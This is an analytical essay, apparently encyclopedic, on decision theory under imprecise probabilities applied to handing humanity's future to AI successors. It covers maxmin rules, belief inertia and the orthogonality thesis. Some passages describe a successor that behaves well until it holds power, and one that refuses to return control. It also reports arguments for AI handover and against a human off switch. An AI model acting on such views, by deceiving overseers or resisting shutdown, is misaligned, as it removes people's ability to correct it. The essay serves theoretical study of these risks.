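# Orthogonality and whether to admit priors on which AI successors pursue worthless goals

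## What does it mean to admit a prior about a successor's goals?

An AI successor is an AI system, or a civilisation of AI systems, that takes over control of the long-run future from humanity. Writers call this transfer "handoff" or "handover", and some of them recommend it. How good the result would be depends mostly on the successor's goals, and no one has ever observed a successor. Someone weighing a handover therefore has to reason from probabilities about those goals, which are hard to settle. They may commit to a single probability distribution or consider several, including some on which the successor probably wants nothing of value. If they consider several and are also cautious, their assessment of the handover depends heavily on whether such pessimistic distributions should be included.

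### Handing over the future

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that we should eventually choose to let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they keep revising their values in the light of moral argument. This need not happen all at once. Governments might grant political rights to digital minds, which could become numerous enough to decide nearly everything by ordinary democratic means. Rival factions might also agree to let AIs dictate the future, each expecting the AIs to take its side.

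Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Torres objects that the label hides a larger group, who also want posthumans to replace our species but want those posthumans to be transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Those descendants would presumably start out with human goals. An AI's goals come from how people built and trained it, so they are much more open to doubt.

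Other similar-sounding proposals stop well short of this. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes having AIs deal with the dangers of powerful AI while humans keep control of longer-run decisions about values. Because humans would be delegating to these AIs, the AIs would not be successors.

The difference matters because a handover may be irreversible. A successor that controls the courts, the economy and the means of force also controls whether humans ever get them back. If its goals are worthless, it has a reason to refuse, because returning control would obstruct those goals, and by then it is far more capable than the people asking. Bentham's Bulldog compares handoff with representative democracy, but voters can remove a representative, and humans lose that power once AIs make up most of the electorate. The same essay sets conditions for handoff, including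 strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, a record of good low-stakes decisions, and a willingness to go on changing their values. People can check for these beforehand, but if the checks mislead them, they may not get a second try. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that someone building AI at a large laboratory expects humanity's disempowerment to be permanent and thinks this is better than extinction. Some would not want a way back. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner whose remarks appear in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, likened AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off.

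### Goals, priors and credal sets

An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to other goals. If a successor builds power stations to run computers that calculate digits of pi, calculating the digits is its final goal and generating electricity is an instrumental one. Let W be the hypothesis that a successor's final goals are worthless, so that a future shaped by them has no positive value. W could be true of a successor that is neither malicious nor incompetent, such as one that runs an industrial civilisation across the galaxy in which nothing is worth having.

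A prior is the probability distribution someone holds over a successor's possible goals before considering the evidence in question. Its probability for W is the total probability it assigns to worthless goals.

On the orthodox view, a rational person has exactly one probability distribution over the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates a difficulty with this view using an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and you are asked how probable it is that the next object will also be toothpaste. Any exact figure looks made up. A successor's goals arguably raise the same problem, since there are no earlier successors to count.

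The alternative is to represent a person's opinion by a set of probability distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The encyclopedia compares it with a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion consistent with the evidence, and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes. To admit a prior is to include it in this set, and an admissible prior is one that can reasonably be included. (Decision theorists use "admissible" differently. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls an option admissible when no other option does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some.) Below, u is the highest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives to W.

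### The maxmin rule

A committee whose members disagree can decide cautiously by judging each option by the member who thinks worst of it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986; journal version 1989) gives this rule an axiomatic foundation. It begins with a thought experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's. Two urns hold 100 balls each, all of them red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the subject knows nothing about the mix in urn B. A winning bet pays $100. The typical subject does not mind which colour to bet on but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

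No single probability for urn B makes sense of that. Anyone who thinks a black ball less than even there must think a red one more than even, and so should prefer betting on red from urn B to either bet on urn A. A set of priors explains the pattern easily. If the set contains every possible mix, the lowest expected winnings on either colour from urn B are $0, against $50 from urn A. (The encyclopedia does note that some experiments find these preferences rarer than people usually suppose.)

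Let C be the credal set, P a distribution in it, and U(a) the utility of what option a brings about. The rule gives each option the value

V(a) = min { E_P[U(a)] : P ∈ C }

where E_P is the expected value according to P, that is, the sum of the utilities in each circumstance multiplied by the probabilities that P gives to the circumstances. The rule then picks the option with the highest V. Hence the name maxmin expected utility: maximise the minimum.

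Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this rule, for some utility function and some closed and convex set C, exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard requirements of order, continuity and monotonicity. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, requires that when someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. The rationale is that one option may do well where the other does badly. The fifth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. If the person strictly prefers at least one option to another, C is unique.

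The theorem derives the set C from preferences but does not establish which distributions ought to be in it. Someone who accepts every axiom may still not know whether a bleak prior about successors belongs in C.

### A worked example

Suppose that handing over is worth 100 if the successor's goals are worthwhile and 0 if W is true, while keeping human control is worth 40 for certain. On a prior that gives W probability p, handing over has an expected value of 100(1 − p). The highest p among the admitted priors is u, so the lowest expected value of handing over is 100(1 − u). This is below 40 when u exceeds 0.6, in which case the rule favors keeping control.

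The figures simplify a good deal. A sure 40 ignores any doubt about what humans would do with the future, and a 0 for W leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. They are enough to show what happens as the credal set grows:

| Probabilities of W in the credal set | Worst case of handing over | Keeping control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 40 | hand over |
| 0.05, 0.2 | 80 | 40 | hand over |
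| 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 | 50 | 40 | hand over |
| 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 10 | 40 | keep control |

Adding a prior to a credal set can lower an option's worst case or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, because the new minimum is the lower of the old minimum and the option's value under the added prior. Keeping control is worth 40 on every prior, so its worst case stays the same, while the worst case of handing over can only fall or stay the same. In this example, admitting a prior therefore either changes nothing or favours keeping control.

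One extreme prior can determine the verdict, however many optimistic priors are in the set. Adding a thousand more priors at 0.05 would leave the worst case at 10, because the rule uses the minimum rather than the average. Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change this. A convex set must also include every mixture of its members, but a mixture of 0.05 and 0.9 lies between the two and so never sets the minimum.

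The maxmin rule strongly favours sure payoffs, as an example from Troffaes shows. A coin's probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, and there are six options with different payoffs. The rule picks the one that pays a sure 2.35, although for every exact probability in that range some other option has a higher expected value. This cannot happen when there are only two options, as in the handover example. If the rule favours keeping control, then some prior in the set ranks keeping control above handing it over, and an opponent of the verdict can ask why the set includes that prior.

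If value divides in proportion to resources, handing over half is worth 50(1 − p) + 20. At u = 0.9 its worst case is 25, which is better than the 10 for handing over everything but worse than the 40 for keeping control. Any proportional split falls between the two pure options, because keeping control yields 40 whatever the successor's goals are and so can't offset the risk of handing over. But value may not divide that way. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep the solar system and leave distant resources to the AIs, because human preferences give those resources little weight. If such a split preserved 38 of the 40 and added another 60 when the successor's goals were worthwhile, its worst case at u = 0.9 would be 44, and the rule would choose it. The choice between handing over everything, for 100 or 0, and keeping control, for 40, therefore assumes that no split this good is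 available.

### Possible, likely, admissible

Arguments about worthless goals tend to slide between three claims:

- W is possible. Some successor that people could build would have worthless final goals.
- W is likely. A successor's final goals will probably be worthless.
- A prior that makes W likely is admissible. Someone may reasonably keep such a distribution in the credal set, whatever else the set contains.

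The orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, supports the claim that W is possible. That claim alone puts almost no constraint on u. A hypothesis can be possible and still have a probability of one in a million on every reasonable prior. If W did, the worst case of handing over would be 99.9999.

Admitting a bleak prior also does not require W to be likely. Suppose someone's best guess for W is 0.05 and a colleague's is 0.9. The first person may think the colleague is probably wrong, yet find no mistake in the colleague's reasoning and no evidence the colleague has ignored. If that is enough to put 0.9 in the credal set, then u is at least 0.9, and under the maxmin rule the first person keeps control despite believing that the successor's goals would most likely be fine. So arguing that W is probably false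 does not answer an opponent who claims only that the bleak prior is admissible, though the opponent cannot establish that claim just by proving that W is possible. To settle the dispute, they need a test of when a prior is reasonable.

Evidence can also help settle the decision without anyone judging whose prior was reasonable. On the usual account, each distribution in a credal set updates separately by Bayes's rule. Suppose people observe something that is six times as likely if a successor's goals are worthwhile as if they are worthless. The prior of 0.05 that they are worthless drops below 0.01, and the prior of 0.9 drops to 0.6, the break-even point. With any stronger evidence, even the 0.9 prior would favor handing over control. Bentham's Bulldog, who agrees that giving control to misaligned AIs would be extremely bad, expects people to be able to verify alignment fairly soon after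 advanced AI arrives. In the example, this amounts to expecting that evidence will lower u.

All of this matters less to someone who uses a single prior and maximises expected value, because they can take the bleak view seriously by giving it some weight. With a weight of 90% on the prior at 0.05 and 10% on the bleak prior at 0.9, the overall probability of W is 0.135 and handing over is worth 86.5. The bleak view would need a weight of about 65% to change the decision. There is still plenty of room to disagree about how much weight it deserves, but small disagreements have small effects.

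Rules for credal sets also differ in how much power they give an extreme prior. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs the maxmin rule with a stricter standard, on which one option ranks at least as high as another only if every prior in the set agrees. If the set contains both 0.05 and 0.9, the priors disagree and neither option ranks above the other. Under this standard, admitting the bleak prior removes the case for handing over control but doesn't provide a case for keeping it.

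## What makes a prior admissible?

Writers on credal sets disagree about what makes a distribution admissible, and the disagreement matters a great deal for W. On the most permissive standard, u is 1 before anyone has looked at any AI system, while on stricter standards it can be much lower.

### From anything possible to what the evidence allows

The simplest standard admits every distribution that obeys the axioms of probability. If a successor with worthless goals is possible, some distribution gives W a probability of 1, or as near to 1 as you like. The worst case for handing over control is then worth 0, and the maxmin rule keeps human control even if control is worth only 1 for certain. Probabilities no longer affect the choice, because the rule compares only the worst possible outcome of each option. By the same reasoning, a patient should refuse any operation that could kill them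 if refusing guaranteed an outcome even slightly better than death. The statistician Peter Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards such all-inclusive sets as trivial models that suit complete ignorance but shouldn't be expected to be much use in practice.

A more demanding standard admits a distribution only if it is compatible with the evidence. The philosopher James Joyce argued influentially for this in 2005, starting from the difference between the balance of evidence and its weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another coin of unknown bias has never been tossed. The evidence favours neither side in either case, but there is much more of it for the first coin. Someone who gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5 in both cases can't express this difference. Joyce holds that giving an exact figure for the second coin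 amounts to acting on evidence one doesn't have, and that a person should instead hold all and only the distributions that the evidence leaves open.

It is harder to say when a distribution is compatible with the evidence. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder revises a proposal by Roger White that unless you know the objective chance of something, your probabilities for it should cover every chance your evidence leaves open. The revision responds to a counterexample from Joyce, in which someone picks a coin at random from an urn containing coins of many biases. For every coin biased towards heads, there is another equally biased towards tails. The chosen coin could have any bias, but the symmetry of the urn makes 0.5 the right probability for heads. In Vallinder's version, the evidence limits how a person may spread probability over the possible chances, and the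 credal set contains every distribution that respects those limits.

For W, this standard is nearly as permissive as the first. Before any evidence comes in, the familiar constraints on rational belief are mostly conditional. If you learn that the chance of an event is 0.3, your probability for it should be 0.3, but this rule doesn't determine how probable it is that the chance is 0.3. Vallinder concludes that for any proposition that could be either true or false, the starting set must run from 0 to 1. Anyone who adopts the standard in this strict form has to include a prior on which W is almost certain. They can't exclude it just for seeming far-fetched, since that would go beyond the evidence.

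Vallinder also gives a reason to doubt that compatibility depends only on chances. His friend Jakob loves spicy food, and they have eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal tonight seems too low and 0.9 seems too high, although it is hard to say which facts about chance rule them out. Someone who wants to exclude bleak priors could similarly claim that a probability of 0.999 for W is out of line with what people know about AI. But the judgment about the curry is based on a record of Jakob's dinners, and there is no such record for AI successors.

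### Considered judgement and revealed preference

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two things that a set of probability distributions might represent. On what Levi calls the "black box" reading, the set lists hypotheses about a single exact probability that a person has but can't identify. On the other reading, the person has no single probability to find, because several distributions are each permissible for calculating expected values. Levi thinks that rational people are often in the second position, and that even superhuman reasoners would sometimes be in it. A person may decline to name a figure because of a "very clear and cool judgment" that any figure would be arbitrary on the available evidence, rather than because of a failure of introspection.

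Suppose someone wavers between 0.05 and 0.9 for W. If these are two guesses at the person's own hidden probability, they should think harder and meanwhile act on their best estimate. If both are permissible, thinking harder may leave both in place. Levi's view thus directly supports admitting a bleak prior, because the evidence about successors' goals is thin and picking the optimistic figure would be arbitrary.

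The argument depends on a judgement that the evidence is too thin to exclude the prior, and Levi does not think the evidence alone determines that judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains, he divides a person's state of belief into what the person takes for certain and a "confirmational commitment", which determines the set of distributions they should hold given those certainties. The two can vary independently, so two people can agree on every known fact about AI and still disagree about whether 0.9 belongs in the set.

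A bleak prior is also easier to admit on Levi's theory than under the maxmin rule, because it has less influence on the decision. Levi asks people to choose an option that comes out best on at least one permissible distribution. When several options pass, a person may compare their worst cases but doesn't have to. With 0.05 and 0.9 both in the set, handing over and keeping control each come out best on one of them, so the person is free to choose either.

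Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem suggests a different reading, in which nobody admits priors and the set is whatever describes the person's preferences. We can find someone's u in the handover example by asking how much a sure future under human control would have to be worth for them to be indifferent between keeping control and handing over. If the answer is 10, then 100(1 − u) = 10 and u is 0.9. Evidence may have shaped those preferences, but the axioms don't require it to do so in any particular way. Two people with the same evidence can satisfy all five axioms, one with u at 0.05 and the other with u at 0.9, and the theorem gives neither grounds to call the other irrational.

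A value of u found in this way is hard to interpret. A person with u at 0.9 may take seriously the idea that successors would want nothing of value, or may think W unlikely and just dislike betting on unknown odds. They would make the same choices in either case, so preferences alone can't settle a dispute about what to believe about successors.

### A best guess with some room for error

Most people who worry about their own estimate don't want to throw it away. Statisticians who study how far a conclusion depends on its prior often use a contamination set, which keeps a best guess and mixes in a limited share of anything else. Let P₀ be the best guess, and let ε be a number between 0 and 1. The set is

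C = { (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ : Q is any distribution }.

Each member takes a share 1 − ε of its probability from the best guess and the remaining share ε from some other distribution Q. Since Q can be anything, the worst choice of Q puts all its probability on the worst outcome the option could have. The value of an option a under the maxmin rule is therefore

V(a) = (1 − ε)·E_P₀[U(a)] + ε·min U(a),

where min U(a) is the utility of that worst outcome. When ε is 0, this is ordinary expected value. When ε is 1, the set contains everything and only the worst outcome counts.

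If the best guess gives W a probability of 0.05, handing over has an expected value of 95 on that guess and a worst outcome of 0. So V is 95(1 − ε), and u is 0.05 + 0.95ε. With ε at 0.1, u is 0.145 and handing over is still worth 85.5. The verdict changes only when ε exceeds about 0.58, which is a high level of distrust in one's own best guess.

This makes the choice less abrupt than having to admit or exclude a prior of 0.9. No prior on which W is more likely than not enters the set until ε is above about 0.47, and each small increase in ε lowers the value of handing over only slightly. That value falls much faster if some outcomes are far worse than nothing. Suppose the worst future a successor could cause is worth −1,000, and the best guess gives that future no probability. Then V is 95(1 − ε) − 1,000ε, which drops below 40 once ε is just over 0.05.

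Someone still has to choose ε, because algebra can't determine it. They might start by investigating how often careful estimates in unfamiliar fields have gone badly wrong, although people may reasonably disagree about which fields resemble this one.

### Belief inertia

Evidence sometimes shrinks the initial set of priors, whichever standard was used to choose it. But a set can be so inclusive that no evidence affects its range. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

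Take a coin of unknown bias. A Beta prior is a distribution over the coin's possible biases, and two numbers are enough to specify it. One is its mean m, which is the probability it gives to heads on the first toss. The other is its strength s, which works like a number of imaginary tosses that the prior counts as already seen. After n real tosses with y heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is

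(s·m + y) / (s + n).

The first example is the set of all Beta priors with strength 2. Their means run from 0 to 1, so the set places no limits on the probability that the first toss lands heads. Someone who starts with this set still learns quickly. If the coin lands tails ten times in a row, the formula gives 2m/12, which runs from 0 to 0.167 as m runs from 0 to 1. If it instead lands heads 500 times in a thousand tosses, the range is only about 0.499 to 0.501.

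If the set includes priors of any strength, the range stays at 0 to 1 after the ten tails, and it would still be 0 to 1 after ten thousand. After ten tails, a prior with mean 0.9 and strength 1,000 gives heads a probability of about 0.89, and one with the same mean and strength 1,000,000 gives almost exactly 0.9. The tails lower the probability of heads on every prior in the set, but for any value below 1, the set contains a prior with a high enough mean and strength to still give heads a higher probability than that.

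The same thing happens to W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if a set gives one of two rival hypotheses every probability from 0 to 1, it still does so after any inconclusive evidence. Six-to-one evidence for worthwhile goals lowers a prior of 0.9 for W to 0.6, but it lowers a prior of about 0.9983 only to 0.99. Priors that started even higher stay closer to 1, so if u was 1 before the evidence, it is still 1 afterwards.

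Joyce considered excluding the most problematic priors but did not endorse this. One could require every prior to give some probability to every interval of biases, and to give heads an initial probability between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. For any value between 0.1 and 0.9, and after any sequence of tosses, some prior that meets both requirements will give heads that probability. The range starts at 0.1 to 0.9 instead of 0 to 1, but no sequence of tosses can narrow it.

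Capping the strength of the Beta priors makes learning possible, and this is the cap that let the first set learn from ten tails. Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio between the Beta distribution's two parameters would make learning possible. That limit is not enough because, by the formula above, it restricts only the mean, so very strong priors with every permitted mean remain in the set.

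Philosophers draw different conclusions from this. Joyce accepts inertia for the coin, reasoning that someone who knows nothing about its bias also knows nothing about how the tosses should change their mind. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) treats the failure of learning as an objection to such wide sets, and according to the encyclopedia, Rinard concludes that the all-inclusive set is never a legitimate state of belief. Vallinder argues that Joyce can't limit inertia to contrived cases. If every proposition starts with a range of 0 to 1, then on the strict evidential standard the range stays there unless the evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation. We would then be as undecided about well-tested physics as about the unknown coin. Someone who admits a bleak prior about successors on this standard would have to admit equally extreme priors about nearly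 everything else.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that the problem is narrower, because belief inertia does not arise for a large class of imprecise opinions. The strength-2 set shows how inertia can be avoided, but someone had to choose the 2, and evidence from the coin did not determine that choice. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma: people who want their beliefs to reflect only the evidence seem to get stuck in inertia, and avoiding it seems to require something besides evidence.

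The trouble comes from updating each prior by Bayes's rule, which removes a prior only if it gave the evidence a probability of exactly zero. A dogmatic prior, one so confident that evidence hardly moves it, can remain even if it gave the evidence a probability of one in a billion. So anyone who admits dogmatic priors and still hopes to learn needs a separate rule for rejecting them.

### Rejecting priors that predicted badly

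Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, provide such a rule. They begin from versions of Ellsberg's urn experiments in which people get to learn over time, and they think that the standard Bayesian model credits people with implausible ambitions about how much they can learn in complicated environments. In their model a person keeps a set of priors but compares how well each one predicted what happened. If E is the evidence so far and t is a threshold between 0 and 1, a prior P stays in the set only if

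P(E) ≥ t · max { P′(E) : P′ ∈ C }.

The person drops any prior that assigned the evidence less than t times the highest probability that any of the priors assigned it. They then update the remaining priors in the usual way.

With the coin, a prior that is certain the coin is fair gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024. The best prior, which is certain of tails, gives it a probability of 1. A threshold of 1/100 therefore removes the fair-coin prior, and a threshold of 1/10,000 keeps it. If the set starts with every possible prior over the coin's bias, the highest surviving probability of heads after n tails in a row is 1 − t^(1/n):

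| Threshold t | Range for heads after 10 tails | Range for heads after 100 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 1/100 | 0 to 0.37 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 1/10,000 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.09 |
| none | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Any threshold above zero is enough to end the inertia, but the evidence doesn't justify choosing one threshold over another. Vallinder, who discusses a simpler threshold rule, considers this the fundamental objection, because discarding a prior for falling below a cut-off goes beyond the evidence, which is what Joyce wanted to avoid. In the table, the three thresholds give nearly the same result after a hundred tails, and with enough tosses the difference disappears. After ten tails, they give different answers about whether a probability of 0.5 for heads is still reasonable. The arbitrariness does the most harm when there is little evidence, as is the case with successors.

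The effect on W can be worked out in the same way. Suppose the set contains every probability for W, and people observe something K times as likely if the successor's goals are worthwhile as if they are worthless. If K is no more than 1/t, even the prior that was certain of W passes the test, so u stays at 1. Beyond that point

u = (1 − t) / (t(K − 1)).

If t is 1/10, u falls below 0.6, the break-even point in the handover example, only if the evidence favours worthwhile goals by more than 16 to 1. If t is 1/100, the evidence has to favour them by more than 166 to 1. These figures don't show whether any observation of real AI systems could provide evidence that strong.

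Unlike a dogmatic prior, a prior of 0.9 for W leaves a probability of 0.1 for worthwhile goals, so it always gives the evidence at least a tenth of the probability that the best prior does. A threshold of 1/10 or lower therefore never excludes it, however strong the evidence. Exclusion is unnecessary because ordinary updating on such evidence will lower the 0.9. The rejection rule is meant for priors such as 0.9999. An opponent of handover can start from a merely pessimistic prior without breaking the rule, but evidence could greatly weaken their case.

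Vallinder makes two more specific complaints about the rule he discusses, which drops any prior that gave the evidence less than some fixed probability. First, someone who learns the exact sequence of a thousand mixed heads and tails all at once might have to discard every prior, because each gives that sequence a tiny probability. Second, the order in which people learn the evidence can affect which priors survive. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05, and a prior gives two observations together a probability of 0.02. If it gives the first 0.04 and then the second 0.5, the rule drops it at the first step. If the observations arrive in the other order and it gives them 0.1 and then 0.2, it survives both steps. Comparing each prior with the best one solves the first problem, because the best prior always passes. It also solves the second, provided that people go back to the original set each time and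 test it against all the evidence together.

Economists also disagree about how much a rejection rule should achieve. According to *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity*, a person in Epstein and Schneider's model who keeps drawing from a single urn eventually learns the truth and is no longer uncertain about the odds. Some experimental subjects don't seem to behave like that. The paper proposes a different plausibility test, which allows some disagreement among priors to last forever. A test can therefore reject bad priors without guaranteeing that the rest will converge.

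We can respond to evidence without permanently admitting or rejecting each prior. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin assign each distribution a degree of reliability and set aside those below a level that depends on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of three tennis matches. In the first, you know the players are evenly matched, so distributions that put a player's chance of winning near 0.5 are by far the most reliable. In the second, you have never heard of either player, so reliability is spread widely. In the third, you know that one player is much better but not which, so the reliable distributions are those near 0 and 1. We could similarly keep a bleak prior about successors at a low reliability and let its influence rise or fall as evidence comes in. But a decision still needs a cut-off, and according to the encyclopedia, Gärdenfors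 and Sahlin say little about how to measure reliability.

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, questions the assumption that creates inertia, which is that the rule for someone with a single distribution applies separately to every distribution in the set. Moss argues that the demands of rationality apply to the set as a whole. If so, a person who has seen ten tails doesn't have to keep the updated version of every prior they started with, and may end up with a narrower set for reasons that can't be found by looking at any one prior. This answers the charge that imprecise opinions make learning impossible, but it leaves open which constraints the whole set should meet, and someone who wants to keep the bleak prior can argue about that too.

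One option Vallinder recommends is to drop the idea that evidence fully determines the set. A person could include only distributions that meet the constraints, but would not have to include all of them. How far to go beyond thin evidence would be partly a matter of taste, with bolder people holding narrow sets and cautious people wide ones. On this view, a prior that makes W likely could be optional, so two reasonable people could apply the maxmin rule and reach opposite verdicts on handing over because only one of them includes that prior.

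Some bleak priors would survive any test of past predictions because they predicted the evidence perfectly. Suppose a coin lands tails ten times, and one prior assigns probability 1 to the coin being rigged to land tails ten times and heads ever after. That prior gave the ten tails a probability of 1, so no threshold can exclude it. A contamination set has the same problem. Suppose the best guess treats every bias as equally likely, and ε is 0.1. Before any tosses, the probability of heads on the eleventh toss ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. After ten tails, the range falls to about 0.04 to 0.10 if the contaminating share covers only ordinary biases, but widens to about 0.04 to 0.59 if it also covers rigged coins. A successor that behaves well until it has power is like the rigged coin. Good behaviour beforehand can't count against a prior that predicted it, so anyone who wants to exclude that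 prior needs some other reason to think it unreasonable.

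## What does the orthogonality thesis establish?

A proof that W is impossible would settle the dispute over bleak priors, because every reasonable distribution would then give W a probability of zero, and u would be 0 on any standard of admissibility. It would rule out even the prior on which a successor behaves well until it has power and then pursues something worthless. Some philosophers come close to believing that W is impossible, because they expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice that a goal is worthless and give it up. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will do this.

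### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) introduced the thesis under that name in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

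Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental reasoning, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Much of the thesis's plausibility comes from this definition. A planner whose goal is to save lives predicts what each plan would lead to and ranks the plans by lives saved. If it ranked them by paperclips instead, its predictions could stay the same. Bostrom is interested in what such systems would do, and the paperclip planner would be just as powerful even if we reserved the word "intelligence" for systems that also have good judgement about what to aim for.

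A superintelligent sand-counter seems absurd, according to Bostrom, because we tend to treat human reactions as facts about the world. He borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. An alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it had evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of absurdity, although it doesn't show that the sand-counter could exist.

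A more serious objection is that an intelligent agent would come to believe that counting sand is pointless, and that this belief would move it to stop. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, which would block the objection. Bostrom thinks the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong. A highly intelligent agent might not acquire the motivating beliefs, it might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation from them, or it might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

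According to the standing-desire argument, an agent may keep pursuing a goal even if it knows the goal is pointless and feels some pull to abandon it. A critic can answer that people sometimes reason their way out of very strong desires. But to refute Bostrom, the critic has to show that no desire in any sufficiently intelligent agent could withstand such reasoning.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. An agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complex goal. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. An AI's goals can still be predictable if the thesis is true. If we know that competent designers wanted an AI to have a certain goal, or that the AI began as a copy of a human brain, we know something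 about what it will pursue.

### A narrower version and a stronger one

W concerns successors that people could build, so it is not quite enough that strange minds are possible in principle. Stuart Armstrong tries to close this gap in *General purpose intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!") and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

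He begins with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that, with impossible amounts of computing power, would pursue any utility function it was given. He then imagines asking AIXI to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G as well as possible. If AIXI would succeed, such a machine can exist, whether or not anyone ever runs the experiment. Someone who denies the thesis for G has to hold that AIXI would fail, that a rich society with a million years to work on the problem would also fail, and that no training scheme or evolutionary pressure could produce the machine.

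As Armstrong points out, these are strong claims. His thought experiment shows that a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to believe them, but not that they are false. A law of nature linking intelligence to motivation would make AIXI fail for some goals, and we can't rule out such a law just because it sounds odd.

Armstrong gives more concrete arguments for AIs of roughly human ability. Humans have pursued an enormous range of goals, and people could presumably build an AI with any goal that some human has had. They could extend the range further by using threats. A person held at gunpoint would put all their skill into whatever task the gunman chose. Similarly, an AI could combine a capable component that cares above all about its own survival with a simple one that checks progress on a task and threatens to erase the capable one if progress stops. The whole system would then work at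 anything the simple component can measure.

He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, since the process that produces it might steer its goals. He distinguishes incompleteness, the claim that there are some goals no superintelligence we could design could have, from convergence, the claim that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to occur even if the builders foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. Incompleteness is easier to believe and would refute the thesis, but it would not exclude W, because that requires ruling out every worthless goal. If no superintelligence could want paperclips but one could still want to count sand, W would remain possible.

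Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a tractable problem, an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that being one involves no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips.

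To see why someone might believe the strong form, suppose aliens offered us a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make the most paperclips, and we would still remember to eat and do scientific research along the way. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same factual questions, so it should be able to do at least as well as an equally capable agent that makes them for pay. The thesis doesn't imply that an agent could achieve a logically impossible goal. If the aliens wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, no payment would help us do it.

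The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this failure made it worse at other things. AIs with worthwhile goals would then have an advantage in any competition for power, which would be a reason to think W unlikely. The strong form removes that reason, but it gives no reason to think W likely, because two kinds of agent can be equally capable while one is far more common.

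### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay written for people who work on AI risk, accuses them of moving between different claims under a single name. One claim is that almost any motivation could accompany high intelligence. Another is that there is a substantial chance of AI with bad motivations. The boldest is that you can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. According to the essay, Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the first claim and have virtually no bearing on how likely any motivation is.

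The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion, since many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". When the essay's author ran a poll on what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though a comment may have pointed them to those answers. These samples are too small to show how common the mistake is, and some respondents to the first poll may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication".

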